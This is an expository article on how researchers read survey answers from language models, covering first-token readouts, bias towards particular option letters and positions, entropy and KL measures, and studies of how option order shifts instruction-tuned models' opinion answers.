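# Answer-label bias in language model survey responses and the signal left after correction

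## How researchers read a survey answer from a language model

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Since about 2022, researchers have given these models opinion polls and values questionnaires. Some want to know which views a widely used model passes on to its users. Others want a cheap substitute for human respondents, and prompt the model to answer as a particular kind of person would. In both cases, researchers must decide how to turn token probabilities into a survey answer, and different methods can give different answers.

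The usual method goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), who turned American opinion polls into a dataset named OpinionQA. Experts had already picked the polls' topics and tested the wording, thousands of people had answered, and the multiple-choice format fits easily into a prompt. Santurkar and her co-authors write of the "opinions" of language models for brevity, but they do not regard the models as having any of their own, only as reflecting those of the people involved in making them.

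### One question, from prompt to percentages

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people in many countries whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. To ask a language model the same question, a researcher writes "Question:" and the wording, then "A. A good democracy" and "B. A strong economy" on separate lines, and ends the prompt with "Answer:". *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses this template and describes the method as the de facto standard.

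The researcher looks up the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. Suppose they are 0.30 and 0.10. The researcher discards the remaining 0.60, which is spread over all the other tokens that could follow the colon, such as "The" or a line break. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the model's recorded response is 75% for democracy and 25% for the economy. This method, called the first-token readout, is appealing largely because a single query produces a whole distribution, as a poll of a thousand people does.

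Many Pew questions offer "Refused" as a last option. Santurkar and colleagues leave it out of the rescaling and report refusal separately, since it has no place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". They keep the other options in the pollsters' order. As a check, they ran every question once with its options in a random order, which was the same for all models. The scores dropped a little, and the overall trends held. Using one random order per question spreads any order effect across the questionnaire, but the answer to each question is still as exposed to that effect as before.

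Commercial providers' interfaces return only the most probable tokens, so an answer letter may be missing from the list. In 2023, OpenAI returned 100 tokens and AI21 Labs returned 10. These were the two companies whose models OpinionQA covered. Santurkar's group assigned a missing letter either the probability left over from the listed tokens or the smallest probability on the list, whichever was lower. The true value cannot be higher than this estimate, but it can be much lower.

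Rescaling discards any probability the model puts on continuations other than the option letters. In OpinionQA the letters together held at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more in models trained on human feedback. The paper treats this as passing a sanity check, but the check is fairly lenient. With 30% on the letters, the reported distribution describes what the model would do if it had to continue with a letter, when 70% of the time it would continue with something else. Some researchers therefore prompt the model to answer with a letter. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues added the instruction "Please respond with a single letter", because without it the five tokens that OpenAI then disclosed included no option letter for most questions.

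### Letting the model write its answer

Researchers can also let the model reply in its own words and then sort the reply into one of the options, rather than reading the probability of each option letter as the first token. Each reply is a single sample, so they must repeat the question many times to estimate a distribution. The two methods can disagree because models built for conversation often begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. If a model always began with its chosen letter, the methods would agree in the long run, because repeatedly sampling the first token reproduces its probabilities.

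In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 OpinionQA questions to six conversational models, ten times each with the options reshuffled, and compared the most probable letter with the option given in the written reply. They sorted the replies with a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples, which reached 99% accuracy. Letter and reply disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 Chat series, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and in 13.3% for the largest, which has 70 billion. Refusals explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

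In the same experiments, one of the OpinionQA prompt variants included a made-up sample question whose answer was "C". With this prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model put its highest first-token probability on "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it was instructed to start with a single letter. The written replies were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that written answers are more robust than first-token answers in instruction-tuned models, and strongly cautions against relying on the first token alone.

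Researchers have since developed more methods, which Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) sort into three families in *QSTN*, a paper on a software package for running questionnaires on models. The first reads token probabilities. The second restricts the output to the valid options or has the model write a percentage for each. The third lets the model write freely and classifies the text afterwards. Researchers must choose whether to ask the questions in separate contexts, one after another in a single conversation, or all at once. This choice also affected how well the simulated answers matched human ones.

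Researchers have no standard method for reading a survey answer from a language model. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on 32 million simulated responses from ten openly available models. They had the models predict how a described person would answer, which is different from asking a model a question without a persona. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Restricting the output to valid options beat the first-token readout by 0.15 on American vote choice in 2016 and by 0.24 on German vote choice in 2017. On seven American attitude questions, the gain was 0.015, which was not statistically significant. On this measure, then, the case against the first-token readout is strong for predicting votes but much weaker for attitudes. For reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they reply,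 the researchers took the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning.

### The models

Developers make a base model by training a network only to continue text, most of it from the internet. They make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further, on sample replies or on human judgements about which of two replies is better, until it reliably does what a user asks. When a survey question offers the answers "A" and "B", a base model's probabilities for those labels are a forecast of how a document containing the question would continue, and nothing specifies who in that document is answering. An instruction-tuned model's probabilities describe how it would reply as the assistant its developers trained it to be.

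OpinionQA covered four base models and five tuned ones, with 350 million to 178 billion parameters. It classified them using what the companies had published, and according to the paper, one of the four base models may also have had some instruction tuning. The tuned models included OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which tended to put nearly all its probability on one option. When asked about approval of Joe Biden, it put more than 99% on a single answer. Dominguez-Olmedo's team surveyed 43 models, from GPT-2 and its contemporaries to Llama 3 and GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones, so the results describe that earlier generation.

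### The questionnaires

Most of the questions come from four survey programmes. One is Pew's American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people in the United States whom Pew recruits through randomly chosen postal addresses and surveys repeatedly. OpinionQA took 1,498 questions from 15 of the panel's polls, held between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from gun ownership to the genetic engineering of animals for organ transplants. For each question, it includes the answers of 60 demographic groups.

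Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach beyond the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave a single instruction-tuned model from Anthropic 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and how they change. A typical question is whether employers should give people of their own country priority over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

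The U.S. Census Bureau runs the American Community Survey every year to collect facts about people, such as their age, their sex and whether they have health insurance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose 25 of its questions and compared the models' answers with the 2019 records of about 3.2 million people. In the census data, how evenly the answers are spread varies widely between questions. Men and women are close to half and half, while nearly everyone answers "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past twelve months. If a model's answers follow the content of the questions, their spread should vary too.

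The model is asked questions such as "What is this person's sex?" without being told about any person, so an even split between the answers might be sensible. The researchers repeated their analysis on questions from the American Trends Panel, Global Attitudes and World Values surveys, which partly addresses this concern.

### Measuring how spread out an answer is

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For k options with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one option has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log k, when all options are equally likely. Because that maximum grows with k, researchers divide by it to get the normalised entropy, h = H / log k, which runs from 0 to 1 for any number of options. The uniform baseline is a respondent who gives every option the same probability and so always has a normalised entropy of 1.

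For the democracy question, for example, Durmus and colleagues report how often people in three countries chose the strong economy and the probability their model gave that answer. The other two columns below are calculated from these figures, assuming for simplicity that everyone else chose democracy.

| Respondent | "A strong economy" | Normalised entropy | KL divergence to uniform (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
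| The model | 1.35% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Entropy does not depend on which option is ahead. A country where 83% chose democracy would have the same entropy as Russia, where 83% chose the economy. To compare two distributions option by option, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only when P and Q are identical. The order matters because the formula weights each option by its probability in the first distribution, P. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.67 bits from the model to the United States and 1.59 bits from the United States to the model.

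When Q is the uniform baseline, every qᵢ is 1/k and the formula simplifies:

KL(P‖U) = Σ pᵢ log(k pᵢ) = log k − H = log k × (1 − h)

For two options and base-2 logarithms, log k is 1, so the last two columns of the table add up to 1 in every row. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues print this identity with k in place of log k, which is wrong because the divergence from uniform never exceeds log k. Their version would give the model a divergence of 1.79 bits on a two-option question, where the maximum is 1, and would allow up to 10 bits on a ten-option question, where the maximum is about 3.3. The error is in a passing remark and does not affect the paper's comparison formula, which uses the KL divergence directly.

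KL divergence also treats options as unrelated categories, which suits most census questions but works badly for attitude scales. If all the humans answered "A great deal", a model that always chose "A fair amount" would count as no closer to them than one that always chose "Not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other.

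### Why pollsters shuffle the options

The order of answer options also affects people's responses. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, telephone respondents more often choose options they hear late in the list (a recency effect), while people who fill in the form themselves more often choose options near the top (a primacy effect). Pew therefore randomises the order of many lists for each respondent. Order still affects each person's answer, but the bias is spread randomly across the options. Pew doesn't shuffle scales, because their order helps people place themselves, but it reverses them for some of the sample. In one abortion question, half the respondents read from "legal in all cases" down and the other half from "illegal in all cases".

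These effects can be small in people. Across 21 American Trends Panel surveys between 2015 and 2018, Pew Research Center (2019) found an average order effect of 3 percentage points on questions where respondents could select every item that applied, and 0 points on forced-choice questions. Both figures are weak evidence about telephone polls, where people have to remember the list.

Dominguez-Olmedo's team borrowed the practice of averaging over answer orders from survey research, citing the textbook *Survey Methodology* by Groves and colleagues. In a survey of people, each person sees one order, and the averaging happens across the sample. Researchers can ask a model the same question in every order, because it has no memory of the previous attempt. The averaging then has to account for the model's bias towards the letter "A" as well as the effect of an option's position in the list.

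## Preference for option letters and positions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first put their 25 census questions to the base models with the options in the Census Bureau's order. The spread of the models' answers, measured by normalised entropy, varied much less between questions than the spread of people's answers does. For any one model, it was similar whether the question concerned sex, births or health insurance.

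Entropy depended far more on the size of the model than on the question. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size added a similar amount, and the larger models often came close to an even split. A spread of answers that barely changes with the question probably comes from something else, so these figures are weak evidence that small models hold firm views or that large ones reflect a diverse public. The researchers looked for the cause in the answer format.

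### Measuring the pull of "A"

Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on "A", whatever "A" stands for. Its answers will suggest a population that is 90% male if the options are "A. Male" and "B. Female", and 90% female if the order is reversed. These percentages are invented, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the same reversal for GPT-2, whose answers suggest a surplus of men in the standard order and a surplus of women in the reverse order.

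To measure this tendency, they ask each question with the options in many different orders, while the letters stay in alphabetical order down the page. A-bias is the average probability of "A" over those orders, minus an equal share:

A-bias = P(Ō = "A") − 1/k

Here Ō is the label the model picks when the order is random, and k is the number of options. The invented model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 in both orders, so its A-bias is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

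Strong views do not affect the A-bias score. If a model responds only to content, it gives each option the same probability in every position. Across all orders, each of the k options is labeled "A" 1/k of the time, so the average probability of "A" is 1/k times the sum of the options' probabilities. That sum is 1, so the average is 1/k and the A-bias is zero. A model that always answers "Male" therefore scores zero, as does one that gives every option equal probability.

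A model can score zero and still prefer some labels to others. With four options, it could give "A" exactly a quarter of its probability and still favour "C" over "D". Possible scores run from −0.5 to 0.5 with two options and from −0.1 to 0.9 with ten. The paper calls A-bias an "absolute" deviation, but the formula keeps the sign, so a model that avoids "A" gets a negative score.

For questions with up to six options, the researchers ran every order of the options, which took up to 720 prompts per question. They limited longer lists to 5,000 orders, and OpenAI's models to 50 because of the cost. All the models showed substantial A-bias. It was particularly strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. Instruction-tuned models showed about as much A-bias as base models.

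This preference explains the link between entropy and model size. On a two-option question, a model that puts 95% probability on "A" has a normalised entropy of 0.29, and one that puts 60% on "A" has 0.97, whatever the question is about. When the researchers averaged over answer orders, the link disappeared. They suggest that models can answer lettered questions only above a certain size.

### Separating the letter from its place

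In the main test, "A" was always the first option, so a high A-bias could come from a preference for the letter or for the top of the list. In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separate the two by shuffling the letters as well as the options, which gives the sex question four versions. A model that always picks "A" and a model that always picks the first option give the same answers to the two versions that list "A" first and opposite answers to the two that list "B" first.

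| First line | Second line | Always picks "A" | Always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Male | B. Female | Male | Male |
| A. Female | B. Male | Female | Female |
| B. Male | A. Female | Female | Male |
| B. Female | A. Male | Male | Female |

For each model and question, the researchers collected 3,000 responses under random combinations, then averaged the probabilities by letter and by place. Without bias, all letters would receive equal shares, and so would all places. The researchers used chi-square tests, which compare observed shares with expected ones, to find differences too large to attribute to chance. The tests had at least a 98% chance of detecting an effect of size 0.1, which corresponds to a 55 to 45 split on a two-option question. A significant result can therefore reflect a small bias.

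Both biases were significant on most questions, and label bias was more common. Position bias faded faster as models grew, while label bias remained widespread at every size. Strength matters more than significance here, and the preference for the letter "A" tended to be stronger than the preference for the first option, particularly in the smaller models. Unlike the primacy effect in people, the preference for "A" persisted even when it appeared further down the list.

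The experiment covered GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA models, but none of OpenAI's commercial ones. Models may also handle its prompts differently from a normal questionnaire, because lists that begin with "B" are rare in ordinary text.

The researchers also replaced the usual labels with R, S, N, L, O, T and six more letters, chosen because they have similar frequencies in written English. Label bias was then significant on somewhat fewer questions, though still on most. Position bias became substantially stronger in both large and small models. Without a strongly preferred letter, the models' choices depended more on the order of the options. Weakening one bias can therefore strengthen the other, so researchers cannot correct for them by measuring each once and subtracting it.

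### The dispute over labels and positions

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, also found that labels matter more than positions on knowledge tests, where every question has a correct answer. They tested 20 models, partly on MMLU, a widely used set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. In a sample of 1,000 questions whose correct answers they had spread evenly over the letters, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%. GPT-3.5 chose "C" most often, at 32.3%.

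Zheng and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation, across letters, of the model's success rate when that letter is correct. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5 percentage points. They then shuffled the letters, so that "B" might label the first option or the last. Shuffling should average out any preference for certain places in the list, but the measure fell only to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the measure fell to 1.0. They conclude that label bias (their "token bias") is a primary cause and that position bias is present but irregular.

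Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, doubt the shuffling test. They ran it on 11 models, moving each option together with its letter, and the change in bias differed so much between models that they call the result inconclusive. They also replaced the letters with rare symbols, such as "§" and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. The bias changed unpredictably either way, though some of the variation may be noise because the symbol experiment used only three of the 57 MMLU subjects. They could not determine how much each bias contributes or why the biases occur.

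GPT-3.5 was also one of the clearer cases in the earlier study. Without letters, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and the 40-billion-parameter Falcon still had a pronounced bias, while two Llama 2 models became slightly more biased on two of the three tests. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters for the openly available models, they also changed how they read the answer. They compared the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length, instead of the probabilities of the letters. The reduction in bias could come from either change.

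In another comparison, Alzahrani and colleagues left the letters in the prompt but scored the option texts, and the bias on MMLU still fell. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise when a model has to output a letter, and the letters' presence in the prompt seems to matter less. This result supports the conclusion of Zheng and colleagues better than their own shuffling test does, but it doesn't show how much of the bias comes from option position.

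Removing letters can have the opposite effect in another task. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write quiz questions and recorded where each model put the correct answer. Llama models often put it under "A", Qwen3 and DeepSeek models under "B", and Gemini models under "B" or "C". When the researchers told the models to leave out the letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first position. Writing a quiz is not the same as answering one, but the result resembles that of the survey experiment with R, S and N, in that order mattered more when the labels were weaker.

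### Why "A"?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that models favour "A" because it is a common first word of English sentences. After "Answer:", a base model could continue with many sentences that begin with the article "A". The first-token readout counts the probability of all these continuations as support for option A, because it measures only the first token. If this is right, part of the A-bias comes from the model predicting ordinary sentences rather than from a preference among labels.

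To test the idea, the researchers changed the label "B" to "I", which begins English sentences even more often than "A", and again randomised both the order and the letters. Small models now favoured "I" over "A", as the researchers had predicted. This is good evidence that these models prefer particular letters, because being first in the alphabet or first on the list would not explain a preference for "I".

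The experiment is much weaker evidence that frequency is the general cause. It changed only one letter, and "I" differs from "B" in other ways, since it is a pronoun and a Roman numeral and breaks the alphabetical sequence. The switch to I-bias appeared in small models, which leaves the preferences of larger ones unexplained. The set beginning with R, S and N does not settle the matter either, because its letters have similar frequencies in written English, whereas the hypothesis concerns how often a letter stands alone at the start of a sentence. Label bias could persist with that set because frequency isn't the whole cause, or because the letters still differ in how often they appear in that position.

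A more serious difficulty is that many models prefer letters that are not words. Alzahrani and colleagues moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter and measured accuracy, which is highest at the letter a model favours. These are their results for Llama 2, in per cent:

| Model | Correct answer at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
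| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 | 44.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.5 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 41.8 | 62.2 | 75.1 | 57.7 |

Only the smallest base model favours "A". Its chat version favours "B", and the larger models favour "C". *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) reports that most models lean towards "B" or "C", with the smallest Llama 2 again the exception. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) instead reports that some models avoid "D", but its test cannot show whether they avoid the letter or the last position.

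Zheng and colleagues considered a related explanation, that some answer letters are more common in the training data. They expected this to give models trained on the same data a shared preference, but found no consistent pattern within model families. They speculate that the bias results from an interaction between the training data, the order in which the model sees it, and the model's size and training settings. Examples in the prompt can also change the bias. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA avoided "C" without examples and favoured it after five. The frequency of "A" as an English word is therefore a plausible explanation for the bias of small base models given an English prompt, but a poor one for other cases. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of option bias as well established and its direction as still disputed.

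### Uncertainty, size and newer models

The preference for a letter has most influence when a model has little else to go on. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, examined 41 openly available models on 12 tests. They rotated the options of each question so that every option stood once at every letter. If a model always chooses the same option, its answers fall equally on all the letters, so only questions on which its choice changes can make the totals uneven. For this design they prove that

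spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

The spread is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the proportion of questions on which the model's choice changes, and the positional skew is the spread calculated on only those questions.

A model could answer "A" whenever it is unsure and otherwise pick the same option whatever its letter. If it is unsure about every four-option question, the spread is 0.43, the maximum. If it is unsure about only a quarter of them, the spread falls to 0.11, although its preference for "A" when unsure is just as strong.

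The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew was only weakly related to accuracy. Within a test, the model's choice tended to change on questions where its two leading options were close in probability. The skew followed the model's general preference among letters, which the researchers estimated on separate questions. Because letters and positions move together in these rotations, Ok and colleagues cannot distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. But their result suggests that better models may look less biased partly because they know more answers, even if their preference for a letter has not weakened. When a census question isn't about a particular person, there is no correct answer for the model to know, so a model that shows little bias on a knowledge test may still show more on a survey.

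Newer models have smaller biases on knowledge tests, though not uniformly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct MMLU answer through all four positions and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy. Without examples or written reasoning, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, 6.6 for the 8-billion version, 12.1 for the 235-billion version, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters) and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. They conclude that size greatly reduces the bias, but the 235-billion Qwen3 had a larger gap than the 8-billion version.

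Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap in most of them, to 2.7 points for the largest Qwen3 and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models had almost no such bias, based on two DeepSeek models in thinking mode. The study's option letters always ran from "A" at the top to "D" at the bottom, so the figures combine the effects of label and position.

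### Where the preference arises inside a model

Each layer of a language model has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward blocks add up vectors fixed in training, with weights that depend on the prompt. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) traced the preference for "A" through both kinds of component in the four sizes of GPT-2. They used the logit lens, which converts a component's output into scores for the tokens it makes more likely.

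They tested the models only on questions whose correct answer was not "A". GPT-2 Large still chose "A" at least 97% of the time on all five question sets, and GPT-2 Small chose it between 32% and 63% of the time, so the bias does not simply shrink with size within this family. The bias persisted when they filled the questions with random characters or words. A few stored vectors in the later layers contributed much of it. One of those vectors in GPT-2 Small also promotes "The", "This", "There", "It", "In" and "We", which are typical first words of English sentences, as the frequency hypothesis would predict. This finding comes from a different method than the "I" experiment. In GPT-2 Large, however, the main vector promotes "A" along with "An", "Aires" and "Ae", which looks more like a preference for a spelling.

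Li and Gao then edited these vectors, and accuracy rose to nearly 100% in many cases. The edit subtracted the direction for "A" but also added the direction for the correct letters with eight times the weight. The gain therefore shows that the vectors can control the answer, but it is weak evidence of what the models would choose without their bias. Some attention heads also gave more weight to "A" than to the correct letter. Since "A" was always first, those heads may respond to either the label or its position.

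More recent models seem to choose an option before they choose a letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion). Right after the last option, the probes could predict which option the model would choose. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the texts, the probes at this point still identified the chosen text but no longer its letter. They could identify the letter only in later layers, close to where the model gives its answer.

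Other work suggests that separate components handle the two steps. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes attention heads that attend mainly to the content of the options, and contrasts them with the "correct letter heads" that Lieberum and colleagues identified in 2023, which attend to the labels and help produce the right one. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) finds that, in models that answer questions about images, label-copying heads single out one label more clearly with some label sets, and that accuracy is higher with those sets.

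Position bias could affect the model's choice of option, and label bias could affect the later step that converts this choice into a letter. Wong and colleagues did not measure either bias, and their questions were easy, with one clearly correct answer. When no option clearly wins, as may happen with a survey question, a letter preference would more easily decide the answer, though this is an inference from their results. They also found that both models represent the first option differently from all later ones, possibly because there is nothing yet to compare it with.

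When a model writes a quiz, the position of the correct answer is partly settled before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues could predict that position better than chance from the model's activations in the question. Adding a vector to those activations in a small Llama model moved the correct answer from "A" to "B" in just over 22% of cases, so the position signal has a causal effect.

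Training on human preferences may add further biases because it often uses a reward model, a second network that scores replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how much the accuracy of five reward models varies with the position of the correct answer, before and after removing the internal directions that represent position. On multiple-choice arithmetic problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in DeBERTa, an older model. In the other four, built on Qwen and Llama, it started between 7.6 and 17.2 points and never fell by as much as 3 points.

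## How far option order moves the answers of instruction-tuned models

Opinion questions, unlike knowledge tests, have no correct answer to keep a model's choice stable when the options are reordered. Most researchers now put these questions to instruction-tuned models, and several studies have measured how much the models' answers change with option order. Most of these studies reverse an ordered scale, such as "Very important" to "Not important at all", instead of trying every order.

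The shifts are often large. Where the researchers report a direction, the answers move towards the end of the list. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found a shift towards "A", the label at the top.

### Nine models on the World Values Survey

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, tested nine instruction-tuned models on 62 questions about values. The models included Llamas ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers asked each model every question in its original form and in eleven altered forms, 25 times per form, for a total of 167,400 interviews. Some alterations changed the options, and others changed the wording, for example by adding typing errors. The researchers numbered the options and told the models to reply with the label alone.

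The researchers expected a primacy effect, as in people who read a list, but found a recency effect in all nine models, which chose the same option more often when it came last than when it came first. The researchers describe the effect as weak in some models and strong in others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, moving an option from first to last raised its frequency by more than 2,000%, to over 20 times the original figure. How much such an increase changes a survey result depends on the starting frequency, since a rise from 1% to 21% and a rise from 4% to 84% are both increases of 2,000%.

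Reversing the options also moved "Don't know", which went from the bottom of the list to the top in the paper's printed example. A model that tends to pick the last option would choose "Don't know" from the original list and "Very important" from the reversed one. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 often failed to give a substantive answer in more than 30% of interviews. The question itself still listed the answers in their original order.

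The paper is also inconsistent about whether the numbers move with the options. In its description of the method, they stay in place, so "Very important" goes from the lowest number to the highest. In its printed example, "Very important" moves to the bottom of the list but keeps the number 1. The shift is a pure position effect if the numbers moved with the options, but if they stayed in place, a preference for high numbers could have produced the same result.

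Kreutner and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Rupprecht's, list how often each model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after a change. These are three of the changes, in per cent of questions:

| Model | Options reversed | Random typing errors | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 58 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53 | 50 | 53 |
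| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 52 | 66 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 47 | 50 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 48 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5 | 2 |

An exact match is a strict test. A model that splits its answers 60 to 40 between two options would produce the same counts in two sets of 25 answers only about 12% of the time, even with an identical prompt. Small models also gave more varied answers when the researchers repeated an identical prompt, so the low figures for the smallest Llama models partly reflect randomness. Randomness alone cannot explain the result for Llama 3.1, because reversing the option order left far fewer of its answers unchanged than typing errors did.

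Gemini and Mistral were among the most stable models, giving the same answers to more than two thirds of the questions after the options were reversed. Their recency effect must come from the rest. Rewording the question changed more of their answers than reversing the options did. The researchers found that larger models were generally more stable, but Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, was more stable under reversal than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Nearly all the models were less stable on long scales than on short ones.

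### Order effects compared with differences between countries

A shift in a model's answers matters more if it is as large as the differences researchers want to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the two in five of the leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions from the global opinion set of Durmus and colleagues, each with a four-point scale.

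The numbers always ran from 1 to 4 down the page, but the scale was reversed between versions, so 1 meant "Very important" in one and "Not at all important" in the other. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, ran each prompt three times and averaged the results. They then rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, which puts neighbouring options a third of a point apart.

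The yardstick was the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114. Changes in format often moved a model's answers further than that. A model's answers would move by 0.114 if they shifted one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. Two researchers who used opposite scale directions could therefore disagree about which country the model resembles most.

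Differences between countries are a somewhat easy benchmark to exceed, however. Each country's figure averages many people's answers, which narrows the gaps between countries, while a model at temperature zero usually gives one answer and moves in whole steps. The comparison shows that scale direction can have a much larger effect than country, but not that the model's views change as much as those of a person who grows up elsewhere.

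The true shifts may be larger than the reported ones. Khan and her co-authors print their effect size as

effect = |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average answers in the two versions and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of all answers that come from each. With equally many answers in both versions, each share is one half, and the formula gives half the difference between the averages. If the researchers calculated the effect as printed, the real differences were twice as large.

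The formula also removes the direction of the shift because it takes an absolute value, so a model that favours the first option can get the same score as one that favours the last. In a second comparison, the researchers had the model reply with either the option's number or its full text. This also changed the answers, although the list of options was the same.

### Phi-3-mini and its personas

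In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) report the size and direction of the effect of option order for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and prompted the model to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. They also tested OpinionGPT, whose developers had trained a separate version of Phi-3-mini on Reddit posts from each group.

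The researchers reversed the scale in half of the samples, then converted all answers back to the original direction and rescaled them from 0 to 1. With personas, the average answer ranged from 0.44 to about 0.50 in the original order and from 0.25 to 0.27 in the reversed order. The gap averaged about 0.20 and was never less than 0.17. For OpinionGPT, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.30. The original order gave the higher average for every group, so answers leaned towards options later in the list both with personas and for OpinionGPT.

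Option order affected the answers far more than persona did. In the original order, the ten personas' averages differed by at most about 0.06, less than a third of the typical order effect. Some differences between personas may have cancelled out in averaging over all questions. Still, a researcher who compared one persona in the original order with another in the reversed order would mostly measure the effect of order.

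Position did not fully determine the answers. If the model chose by position alone, an average of 0.47 in the original order would become 0.53 after the reversal and conversion, because the two averages would add up to 1. For the male persona they were 0.47 and 0.26, which add up to 0.73. The model therefore leaned towards the options that the survey prints first, and its preference for later positions partly hid this.

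The prompt may have exaggerated the preference. Its instructions give "4: Agree strongly" as an example of a correctly formatted answer, although the sample question above it lists that option as number 1. Wang and colleagues had found that a sample answer of "C" drew a Llama 2 model towards "C", so a sample answer beginning with "4", usually the last option on a four-point scale, could draw Phi-3-mini towards the end of the list. Williams and colleagues instead point to the model's small size. They attribute the effect to the underlying model because it appears both with personas and after the extra training, but both setups used the same instructions.

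### What a low consistency score means

A newer study seems to show an even stronger effect. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with opinion questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The factual questions came from MMLU and two other tests. The opinion items came from the World Values Survey, the Political Compass Test and ValueBench, a collection of items on values. The researchers varied each prompt in seven ways and measured consistency as

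C = max n(y) / N

where N is the number of variants of a question and n(y) is the number of variants that received answer y. If a model answers five variants with A, A, A, B and C, its consistency is 0.6. The averages for four kinds of change were:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Different option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Different labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
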